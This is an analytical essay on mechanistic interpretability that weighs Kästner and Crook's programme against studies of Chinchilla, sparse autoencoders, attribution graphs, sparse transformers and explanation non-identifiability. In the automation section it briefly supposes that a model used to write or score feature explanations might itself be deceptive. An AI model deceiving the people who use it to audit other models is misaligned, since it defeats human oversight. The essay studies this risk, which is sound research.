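Researchers disagree about which work belongs to the field. Kästner and Crook define it by the coordinated practice described above, so their definition is broad. It even includes representation engineering, the top-down approach mentioned earlier, although the researchers who proposed that approach presented it as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Barez and colleagues are stricter about methods and require researchers to intervene on a network's internals.

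Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability by the explanations it produces, which must meet four conditions. They must be about the network itself rather than the larger system around it (model-level) and refer to things that exist in the network rather than convenient fictions (ontic). They must also trace a continuous chain of causes (causal-mechanistic) and make claims that experiments could prove wrong (falsifiable).

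Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, show that people use the word in four senses, of which only two have to do with the content of the research:

| Sense | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that explains networks through their causal mechanisms |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that calls itself mechanistic |
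| Broad cultural | Any research on interpreting AI models, especially language models |

The choice of definition determines which successes support the central argument. The study of CLIP is Kästner and Crook's main evidence that looking inside a network helps people foresee failures. In it, Goh and colleagues combined several ways of examining neurons, so their work fits a definition based on coordinated practice. However, they did not trace a continuous chain of causes from the image to the classification, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi require. The curve study comes closer, but its chain runs only from the pixels to ten neurons in the fifth layer, long before the network's output.

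A broad definition makes it easier to claim that the programme already works. But its successes then include studies that found a few informative neurons, and these give little reason to expect an account of a whole network. A narrow definition would make the claim more interesting and easier to test, but it would exclude much of the evidence. Kästner and Crook need to use one definition throughout. They can't count the CLIP study as a success under the broad definition and then credit the whole field with the severe testing that the curve circuit received.

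### Rabiza's more cautious version

Rabiza recommends the same three activities as Kästner and Crook but makes a weaker claim, that they can open the black box "at least partially". He also suggests that, because mechanisms have several levels, researchers could give an engineer a detailed account of a circuit and a customer a simple overview of the same system. It is not yet clear whether customers would understand such an overview, and he calls for studies with the people concerned.

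He is doubtful partly because a correct account of a network's internals may make no sense to the people who need it. Some features don't correspond to any familiar concept, and detailed explanations require technical knowledge that most users don't have. He also draws on the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), who distinguishes several kinds of transparency. Taking a network apart shows how its components are connected, but it may not reveal the high-level rules the whole system follows. It also doesn't show what happened on a particular computer during a particular run, including any errors introduced by the hardware or the translation into machine code. Causal abstraction may help with the rules, since it tests a high-level algorithm directly, but not with the hardware.

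Rabiza's most serious concern is complexity. In a large network, the behaviour of each component may depend so heavily on the others that nobody can explain it separately. He thinks mechanistic analysis may in practice be limited to small subsystems, as it often is in neuroscience. For networks that researchers can't analyse part by part, he suggests topological explanations, which explain a system's behaviour by the overall pattern of its connections without assigning a function to each part. If he is right, researchers could produce many good mechanistic explanations and still lack the account of a whole network that Kästner and Crook want.

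## How much of a large network has been explained

Rabiza's doubts reflect the common objection that large networks have too many parameters, interacting in too many ways, for anyone to explain them mechanistically. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers look for patterns that involve many parameters, so they don't have to examine each one. Because the same pattern may recur throughout a network, there is less to understand than the parameter count suggests. Researchers can also automate some of the work.

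The curve detectors in InceptionV1 support the point about recurring patterns, since their symmetry reduced what people had to understand by a factor of about 50. But the same reduction would still leave 3.5 billion of GPT-3's parameters to understand. The reply therefore depends on whether researchers can describe a language model in much larger pieces.

A related objection is that new models appear faster than anyone can explain the old ones. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

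### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Early circuit studies used small language models, such as a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same techniques on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion. They gave it questions with four answers labelled A to D and studied how the model gets from the text of the correct answer to its letter, but not how it determines which answer is correct.

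Versions of Chinchilla with one and seven billion parameters scored 25 and 26 per cent when they had to give the letter of the correct answer, about the same as guessing. The largest version scored 68 per cent, so researchers could not have learned how it does this by studying the smaller ones.

Each component of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, so Lieberum and colleagues could calculate how much each one directly raised the score of the correct letter. Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, which makes 5,200 components. On average over 128 questions, 45 components accounted for 80 per cent of the total positive effect. As a check, they copied the outputs of these 45 components from a run on one question into a run on another. Chinchilla then mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

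The most interesting components were the "correct letter" heads. At the end of the prompt, such a head attends to the label of the correct answer and copies it to the output. The researchers found that they could reduce the head's queries and keys to three dimensions without making it perform any worse. They guessed that these dimensions stand for a position in a list, such as "second item", and changed the prompts to find out:

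- Removing the introductory sentence or changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference.
- With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only between a third and half of the loss.
- With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The guess was only partly right, because the heads also depend on the particular letters A to D. An account that worked well for ordinary exam questions predicted only part of what happened when the labels changed, which bears on Kästner and Crook's claim that mechanistic knowledge lets people predict behaviour on new inputs. Lieberum and colleagues expect the details they could not capture to matter for stranger inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D.

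The study also found fewer recurring patterns than the work on curves. The heads fell into four groups without sharp boundaries. Some heads mostly attended to one fixed letter, and most of the MLPs helped with only one or two letters. An ability that looks general thus depends partly on components that don't follow a general rule. Understanding one of these components doesn't explain the others the way understanding one curve detector explains other curve detectors.

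### How a sparse autoencoder works

Attention heads and MLPs are large and may each have several functions. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI tried to find smaller units in their companies' models by training sparse autoencoders, which express activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If superposition is real, this should separate features that share neurons.

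Let x be the activations at one layer. The first half of the autoencoder computes how active each feature i is:

f_i(x) = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

The second half tries to rebuild x by adding up the directions d_i of the active features, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their autoencoders to minimise the average of

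‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, and a larger λ puts more weight on using few features.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The activations (1.2, 1.6) equal 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, but they also equal twice the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the penalty is 2.8λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so training favours the description with a single feature. The formula does not include what the features mean or how the network uses these activations later. The method assumes that the sparser description usually corresponds to the network's own features.

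### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. They trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the activations halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any token. One feature responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code or to discussions of deception. Changing a feature's activation could change what the model did, which suggests that at least some of these features play a part in its computations.

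The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million that were active.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps the k most active features and sets all others to zero. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, and only 7 per cent of the features were unused.

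To measure how much the dictionary missed, Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place of the real activations at that layer. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its computing power. A more common measure compares this loss with the loss from deleting the activations, and the same dictionary scored 98.2 per cent on it. Gao and colleagues prefer the first figure because deleting the activations does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison.

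Despite the 10 per cent figure, the dictionary may capture more than a tenth of what GPT-4 does, because language models improve slowly with additional computing power and one trained with a tenth as much can still do a great deal. But the missing part may well include some of the abilities that distinguish GPT-4 from weaker models, which are among those people most want to understand.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. The researchers' formula for the error fitted better when it included an amount that no dictionary size would remove. They suggest that activations may contain structure that sparse features don't capture. Two dictionaries for the same layer may also contain different features if their training started from different random values.

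### Attribution graphs

A dictionary lists the features at one layer, but it doesn't show how the network computes one feature from others. Researchers use transcoders to study this. As *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) explains, a sparse autoencoder reproduces its own input, whereas a transcoder takes an MLP's input and approximates its output. A transcoder can therefore stand in for the MLP, with the advantage that its internal units are sparse features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace a feature's activity back through earlier layers, one step at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025) developed this method into the attribution graph.

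To make a graph, the researchers run the model on a prompt and replace its MLPs with transcoders, which approximate them imperfectly. They then add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the approximation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the resulting "local replacement model" behaves exactly like the original, but only on this prompt, because any other prompt would need different corrections.

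Next, they fix the attention weights and the rescaling factors at the values they have on this prompt. The influence of one active feature on the input to another is now a matter of multiplication and addition. The contribution of a source feature s to a target t, as given in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), has the form

A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

Here a_s is the activity of the source. The weight w_{s→t} measures how strongly the direction s writes to the residual stream, after passing through the layers in between, matches the direction t reads from it. If s has an activity of 3 and the weight is 0.5, s adds 1.5 to the input of t. The nodes of the graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the correction terms and the possible next tokens. A graph can be very large even after weak nodes are removed (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps up to 7,500 features),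 so people usually group related features and label them by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote the answer "Austin". This suggests that the model identified the state as an intermediate step, although the graph also contained a more direct link from Dallas to Austin.

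A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the features for California instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than the graph alone, because a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not be expected to name the capital of California.

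Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published examples are a favourable selection. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small part of what the model is doing.

### One token on one prompt

An attribution graph explains one token of the response to one prompt, so it is a local explanation, like LIME's. Both use a linear approximation near a single input. Explaining a 200-token answer would take 200 graphs. The scope is narrower still for models that generate images. According to *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to such models, one graph explains a single feature at one position and one step of the generation process.

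Researchers would prefer feature connections that hold for all prompts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) observe in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that these general connection weights between transcoder features are too noisy to give clear circuits, which is why Ameisen and colleagues had to analyse one prompt at a time.

Because the attention weights are fixed, a graph also can't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. In Chinchilla's case, this was the main thing to explain. A graph of this kind could show that a head copied the letter C to the output, but not why the head had attended to C.

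Kästner and Crook could reply that the graphs, unlike LIME's explanations, are connected to one another. Two graphs for the same model use the same dictionary, so a Texas feature that appears in one can appear in another, and researchers can check whether it plays the same role there. Over time, these checks might produce a general account of what the feature does. Prompt-specific work could contribute to a holistic explanation in this way, but the experiments with changed labels in Chinchilla are a reason not to assume that findings from different prompts will fit together.

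In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) support mechanistic interpretability as a research programme and share Kästner and Crook's criticism of divide-and-conquer methods. But they conclude that most current research addresses only fragments of the task, such as locating a feature or finding a circuit, and falls short of a holistic understanding.

### Transformers with few connections

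Another way to get more general explanations is to train networks that are easier to interpret. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

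The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens. For each task they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could do it with every other node fixed at its average activity. A node here is a single neuron or an equally small part of an attention head or the residual stream. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely harmed performance on the task.

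One task was to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The four main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses nine. No one has come closer to a complete account of a behaviour in a language model, though the behaviour is very simple and the model very small.

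A second circuit gives better evidence that mechanistic knowledge helps with prediction. The model's task was to end a Python list with one closing bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two. The same number of opening brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two of them give 0.2 among ten tokens but only 0.05 among 40. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would use too few brackets at the end of a long nested list, and it did. They could also make it use too many by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list.

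This is a clearer success than the study of CLIP. The neurons in CLIP suggested that written labels might mislead the model, but researchers could also use the bracket circuit to predict how the error would depend on the length of the text. Long lists also misled dense models of similar ability, so the researchers had learned something about ordinary networks.

Sparse models, however, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues have not been able to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, and say that fully explaining the most advanced models this way will be infeasible. They studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit had 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt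 they could have traced it without starting from a particular task.

They also tried to explain an already trained dense model by training a sparse one to match its computations, together with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They hope to train sparse models like this for narrow but important behaviours, such as deception.

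Later work on these models examines single weights. In a dense network, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. If this result holds up, researchers could describe parts of a sparse network without first choosing a task. The result doesn't help explain the networks that companies sell, which are dense.

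Gao and colleagues also mention the more pessimistic possibility that capable language models do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Better methods would then reveal larger and larger circuits that nobody could summarise.

### Automation

Spending one minute on each of the 12 million active features in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet would take a person 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work, and would cover only one layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a later edition of the same paper, calls exploring so many features an important open problem and doesn't claim to solve it. Dictionaries of this size therefore require automation, and Kästner and Crook's reply depends on how well the automation works.

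Language models can help check feature descriptions. For several features, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well about 1,000 texts matched the proposed description. Texts that strongly activated a feature almost always matched, but the researchers had picked features with straightforward meanings so that the ratings would be reliable.

Automatic scores can also make an explanation look better than it is. In their 2024 paper on autoencoders, Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "stop" at the end of phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic method gave a high score to the explanation that the feature responds to the word "stop". This explanation has perfect *recall*, because it covers every case in which the feature is active, but poor *precision*, because the feature is inactive in most of the cases the explanation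 covers. If 50 out of 1,000 uses of "stop" follow "don't" or "can't", recall is 100 per cent and precision is 5 per cent. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific. Measuring precision for explanations in ordinary English required too much computation, so they used a less demanding method that describes features by short sequences of words.

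Tools can also partly automate circuit analysis. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups the features in an attribution graph so that people spend less time labelling them, but each graph still covers only one prompt.

Researchers have to trust the model that writes or scores the explanations. They can easily check a sample by hand for a feature about bridges, but it would be harder to check millions of explanations for signs that a model is deceptive, especially if the model doing the explaining might be deceptive too.

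### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Mathematics also limits what automation can guarantee. Treating each attention head and MLP in Chinchilla as one component gives 2^5200 possible sets of components, or more than 10^1,500. No search could try them all, so the question is whether any shortcut always works.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham studied this question for multi-layer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025). They proved that many versions of the problem, such as finding the smallest circuit sufficient for a behaviour, are hard in Bassan and colleagues' sense, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Many versions stay hard even if one limits certain properties of the network or circuit, or accepts an approximate answer. Some more modest questions are easier.

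These results concern the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to explain. Companies routinely solve large scheduling problems that are hard in the same sense, because real schedules have structure that a program can exploit. Kästner and Crook's claim that recurring patterns reduce effective complexity amounts to saying that trained networks have such structure too, and the results don't contradict it.

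A circuit also doesn't have to be the smallest possible to be useful. The search by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues left some unnecessary nodes, which they removed by hand before explaining the circuits. We can't infer much about whether people can understand a circuit from how computationally hard it was to find.

However, the results mean that nobody should expect a general procedure guaranteed to find the smallest circuit for a behaviour in every network. Faster computers wouldn't help much, because the difficulty can grow exponentially with the size of the network. When an automatic search returns a circuit, researchers still have to test it with interventions, and they usually can't rule out a smaller one.

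### Keeping up with new models

The objection about speed is easier to test, because we can compare the dates on which models and studies came out.

| Model | Model made public | Study published | What the study covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | July 2023 | One step in answering multiple-choice questions |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | June 2024 | Features at one layer |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | March 2024 | May 2024 | Features at one layer |
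| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | March 2025 | Selected prompts |

Templeton and colleagues published their dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet 11 weeks after the model's release, while customers were still using that version, so mechanistic research doesn't always come too late. Once researchers have a method, they can apply it to a new model fairly quickly. But none of the four studies comes close to describing its model's entire functional structure, and the quicker ones are no more complete than the slower ones. Even when researchers extract features quickly, they may not have had time to study them.

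All four studies come from the companies that built the models. For the leading commercial models, only people inside the company have the complete access that makes Kästner and Crook optimistic about mechanistic research. Templeton and colleagues don't report how large Claude 3 Sonnet is, and they left the units off some of their graphs for safety and competitive reasons. Outsiders therefore find it difficult to repeat the work or test its conclusions, although Kästner and Crook's programme depends on many researchers checking one another's results.

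## Whether a network has separable parts and a single correct explanation

Kästner and Crook's programme would fail if large networks had no parts that anyone could understand separately. It would also face a serious problem if researchers could divide a network in many ways that all passed their tests and had no good reason to prefer one. These problems are different, since a network might have separable parts and still allow several accounts of what they do.

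### The argument from complex systems

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that a trained network is a complex system, with huge numbers of components joined by weak, nonlinear connections. Scientists usually study such systems at a higher level. Meteorologists, for example, don't forecast the weather by tracing every molecule in the air. People often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because too many small influences were involved, and a language model's decisions may be just as hard to explain step by step.

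They also argue that a short description of an advanced model has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. The model's weights fill terabytes, but an explanation that someone can keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, a billion times less. If such a short description captured what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

Kästner and Crook don't need the explanation to fit into a paragraph, though. Medical textbooks run to thousands of pages, and doctors specialise. A single sentence can also describe many weights. If part of a model stores the capitals of all countries, we can say so briefly, although nobody could build a smaller model from that sentence. But we also couldn't learn from it that the model has one of the capitals wrong. The point about unusual cases is the strongest part of the argument, and it fits the findings in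 Chinchilla, where a neat account of the "correct letter" heads worked much less well once the answers had unusual labels.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has a poor record. In 2021 researchers found that the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT shared a clear pattern, but the pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of texts. In March 2025 Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results, including doing worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. These are real setbacks for particular methods. However, their list of failures includes saliency maps, which are case-specific explanations, and their article came out before the work on sparse transformers, where a circuit for closing brackets let researchers predict a new kind of error. After that result, it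 is hard to maintain that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

### Steering a model from the top down

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It starts with patterns of activity across many neurons, and doesn't ask how the network produces them. In a simple version, researchers record a layer's activations h while the model responds to honest and to dishonest instructions, and take the difference between the two averages:

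v = mean(h, honest) − mean(h, dishonest)

The dot product v · h then indicates how "honest" the model's state is on a new prompt. To change the model's behaviour, researchers replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, such methods have made models more honest, more resistant to attacks and less able to use dangerous knowledge.

Andy Zou and colleagues introduced representation engineering in 2023 as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, by which they mean breaking a network down into circuits. Representation engineering fits Kästner and Crook's broader definition of mechanistic interpretability, because a direction across thousands of neurons can be a robust pattern that helps produce the system's behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, likewise reject the charge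 that the field is reductionist. They argue that mechanisms exist at many levels and that researchers don't have to treat the lower ones as more real.

That settles most of the dispute about the word "mechanistic". But an engineer can steer a model along the direction v without knowing which components write to it or which ones use it later. If top-down methods succeeded and the search for circuits failed, she would have useful controls but no account of how the parts work together. Kästner and Crook may call top-down work mechanistic, but its successes don't show that a holistic explanation is possible.

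### Lesions in a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience methods on a chip that people already understand, the MOS 6502, which powered early home computers such as the Apple II. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked which games still started. About 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many made no difference. The others mattered for only one or two games, and some only for Donkey Kong. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game, but a neuroscientist who got the same results from a brain might conclude that it had an area for Donkey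 Kong. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although this revealed little about what those transistors do. They concluded that the methods revealed interesting structure in the data but didn't show how the chip processes information.

The chip's designers gave it separable parts, such as registers for storing numbers and a unit for arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't suggest that complex systems lack them. It does suggest that deleting components one by one can miss a system's real parts and point to false ones, which is worrying for a field that relies heavily on deletion. It also weakens Kästner and Crook's reply that full access makes networks much easier to study than brains. Full access wasn't enough for Jonas and Kording, who knew every connection, could record every transistor and could intervene wherever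 they liked.

A better reply is that they ran a series of standard analyses without using the results of one to design the next, whereas Kästner and Crook recommend forming hypotheses and testing them. Hobbyists have worked out many of the 6502's circuits by tracing its connections. But they already knew what an adder and a register are, and researchers studying a language model may lack the equivalent concepts. Kästner and Crook expect researchers to invent such concepts. They see little reason to think that networks contain structure too alien for people to grasp, though they admit that this is a serious challenge.

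### Systems that nobody can predict without running them

A more radical objection appeals to computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to learn its outcome than to let it run. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without simulating every day in between, but ecologists seem to have no such shortcut for predicting how a new species will change a forest. If an advanced AI system in its environment is more like the forest, even detailed knowledge of its circuits will allow only broad forecasts of what it will do.

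The objection is strongest for systems that act in the world over long periods. A single run of a network usually takes little computation, and the hard part is knowing which inputs to try. Irreducible systems can also contain predictable parts. In the Game of Life, simple rules switch the cells of a grid on and off, and no general procedure can predict the long-term fate of every pattern. But a glider, a pattern of five cells, is easy to predict because it moves one square diagonally every four steps until it meets something else. Safety engineers may often need only this kind of partial prediction, which the bracket circuit made possible for one sort of error.

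Rabiza reports a more practical doubt from the philosopher Daniel Kostić, who thinks that complete knowledge of a deep network's components, activities and organisation is unattainable in practice, even if it is possible in principle. Kostić and others propose topological explanations for systems whose parts depend too much on one another. Rabiza also recommends this network-level alternative.

News spreading through a group shows how such an explanation works. Suppose 1,000 people stand in a circle and each knows only the five nearest people on each side. News then takes about 50 steps on average to travel between two people. If we replace a few of these acquaintances with random ones, the number of steps falls sharply, because the new links connect distant parts of the circle. We can explain the drop without knowing anything else about the people.

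An explanation of this kind might help an engineer understand why a language model still works after she deletes some of its neurons. But it couldn't help her understand why the model recommends one drug over another, because that depends on the information the connections carry. Explanations at this level therefore don't answer the questions that Kästner and Crook care about most.

### Separability as a matter of degree

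Kästner and Crook's general answer to these doubts is that systems are decomposable to different degrees, and that researchers can find out how decomposable a particular network is only by trying to decompose it. They don't expect functions to match neurons or layers, since a part may be a circuit or a direction spread over many neurons. Better methods may also reveal parts that current ones can't detect.

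We can make the idea of degrees more precise by deleting parts in pairs. Let E(i) be the loss in performance when we delete part i, and E(i, j) the loss when we delete both i and j. The interaction between them is

I(i, j) = E(i, j) − E(i) − E(j)

If the interaction between two parts is zero, we can study them separately, at least as far as this test goes. Suppose instead that two attention heads can replace each other. Deleting either one alone doesn't reduce accuracy, but deleting both reduces it by 20 percentage points. The interaction is then 20 points, and anyone who deleted one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

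Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often behave much as before after losing whole layers, and they infer that we learn little from studying single components. But the same result might also mean that some layers can stand in for others, which researchers could discover by deleting layers in combination. Chinchilla's 5,200 attention heads and MLPs form about 13.5 million pairs, which may be feasible to test, but larger groups soon become too numerous to test.

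Treating separability as a matter of degree is reasonable, but it weakens the conclusion, because researchers who can isolate only some of a network's functions won't have a holistic explanation of it.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

Even if a network has separable parts, researchers still need criteria that single out one account of them. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations and ask whether the usual criteria of mechanistic research ever rule out all explanations but one.

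They trained networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and a single output, and it computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. There are several ways of doing this with simpler logical operations, for example:

- (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)
- (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. Starting with the network, they tested every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They found an average of 536 consistent ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, or 45,543 interpretations in total. They also took two algorithms for computing XOR and used the swap test of causal abstraction to look for neurons that held the intermediate results. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network.

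One neuron can have several readings. For example, if its activation is the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1, then it is an OR gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and an AND gate if we set the threshold at 1.5.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 explanations when the search started with circuits and 8 when it started with algorithms. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but the effect levelled off at about four gates. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one either.

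Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Not all of these explanations compete. The study treats two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network may do the same job twice, in which case both are correct. Likewise, the neuron in my earlier example has both an OR threshold and an AND threshold. Testing a circuit in isolation is also a lenient criterion, because it shows what the neurons can do by themselves, but not whether the network depends on them. In the study of sparse transformers, the researchers also deleted each circuit from the intact model, and performance collapsed.

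Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter criteria along these lines and accept that large language models may be different. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why, and a single circuit that works is not enough to show it.

### Mappings that can fit any algorithm

The swap test depends on how the researcher matches activations to the algorithm's variables. In the earlier example, a group of neurons held x + y in a network that added three numbers. Later versions of the test first transform a layer's activations into new coordinates and look for x + y in some of those coordinates. Researchers normally use a linear transformation, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

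Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the translation, apart from being reversible, we can match practically any network to any algorithm for the same task. They describe their assumptions as relatively weak. Two of them are:

- **Input-injectivity:** different inputs always produce different activations in a layer, so no information about the input is lost.
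- **Output-surjectivity:** for every possible output, there are activations in the layer that lead to it.

A network can add x, y and z without ever computing x + y. Because its activations preserve all the information about the input, a complicated enough translation can calculate x + y from them and store the result in a separate coordinate. If the algorithm predicts an output of 14 after a swap, we can choose a translation back that produces activations leading to 14. The network then passes the test, even though only the translation computed x + y.

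Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice with language models whose weights were still random. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. With a powerful enough translation, the untrained models passed the swap test in 100 per cent of cases. The smallest trained Pythia models also passed, even though they can't do this task. As training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect score.

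Linear translations avoid the problem, which is a good reason to use them. However, there is growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear test could miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated the translation may be. One practical safeguard would be to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network and count only the difference between the two scores.

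Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in philosophy in 1988. He argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of computer, if we may freely choose which physical states stand for which computational ones. Many replies restrict that choice. The same restriction seems right for neural networks, but it means we learn little from a perfect score on the swap test unless we also know what kind of translation produced it.

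### Dictionaries that depend on the random seed

With sparse autoencoders, researchers don't have to propose an algorithm in advance, because training produces the features. The result still depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed, which determines their random starting weights. They then paired the features of two dictionaries so that the average similarity was as high as possible. The similarity of two directions u and v was

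cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Each feature has one direction for detecting it and another for rebuilding the activations. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

For one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features had 42 per cent of their features in common. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

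That last figure is surprisingly high. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of appearing in each of the other dictionaries, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3 per cent, would be missing from all eight. So the dictionaries don't look like random samples from one pool of features that are equally easy to find. Some features appear reliably, but whether many others appear depends on the seed.

We can't dismiss the unshared features as noise. Shared features were easier to interpret on average, but many unshared ones also had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its nearest partner in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only that other dictionary might never have learned about the first feature.

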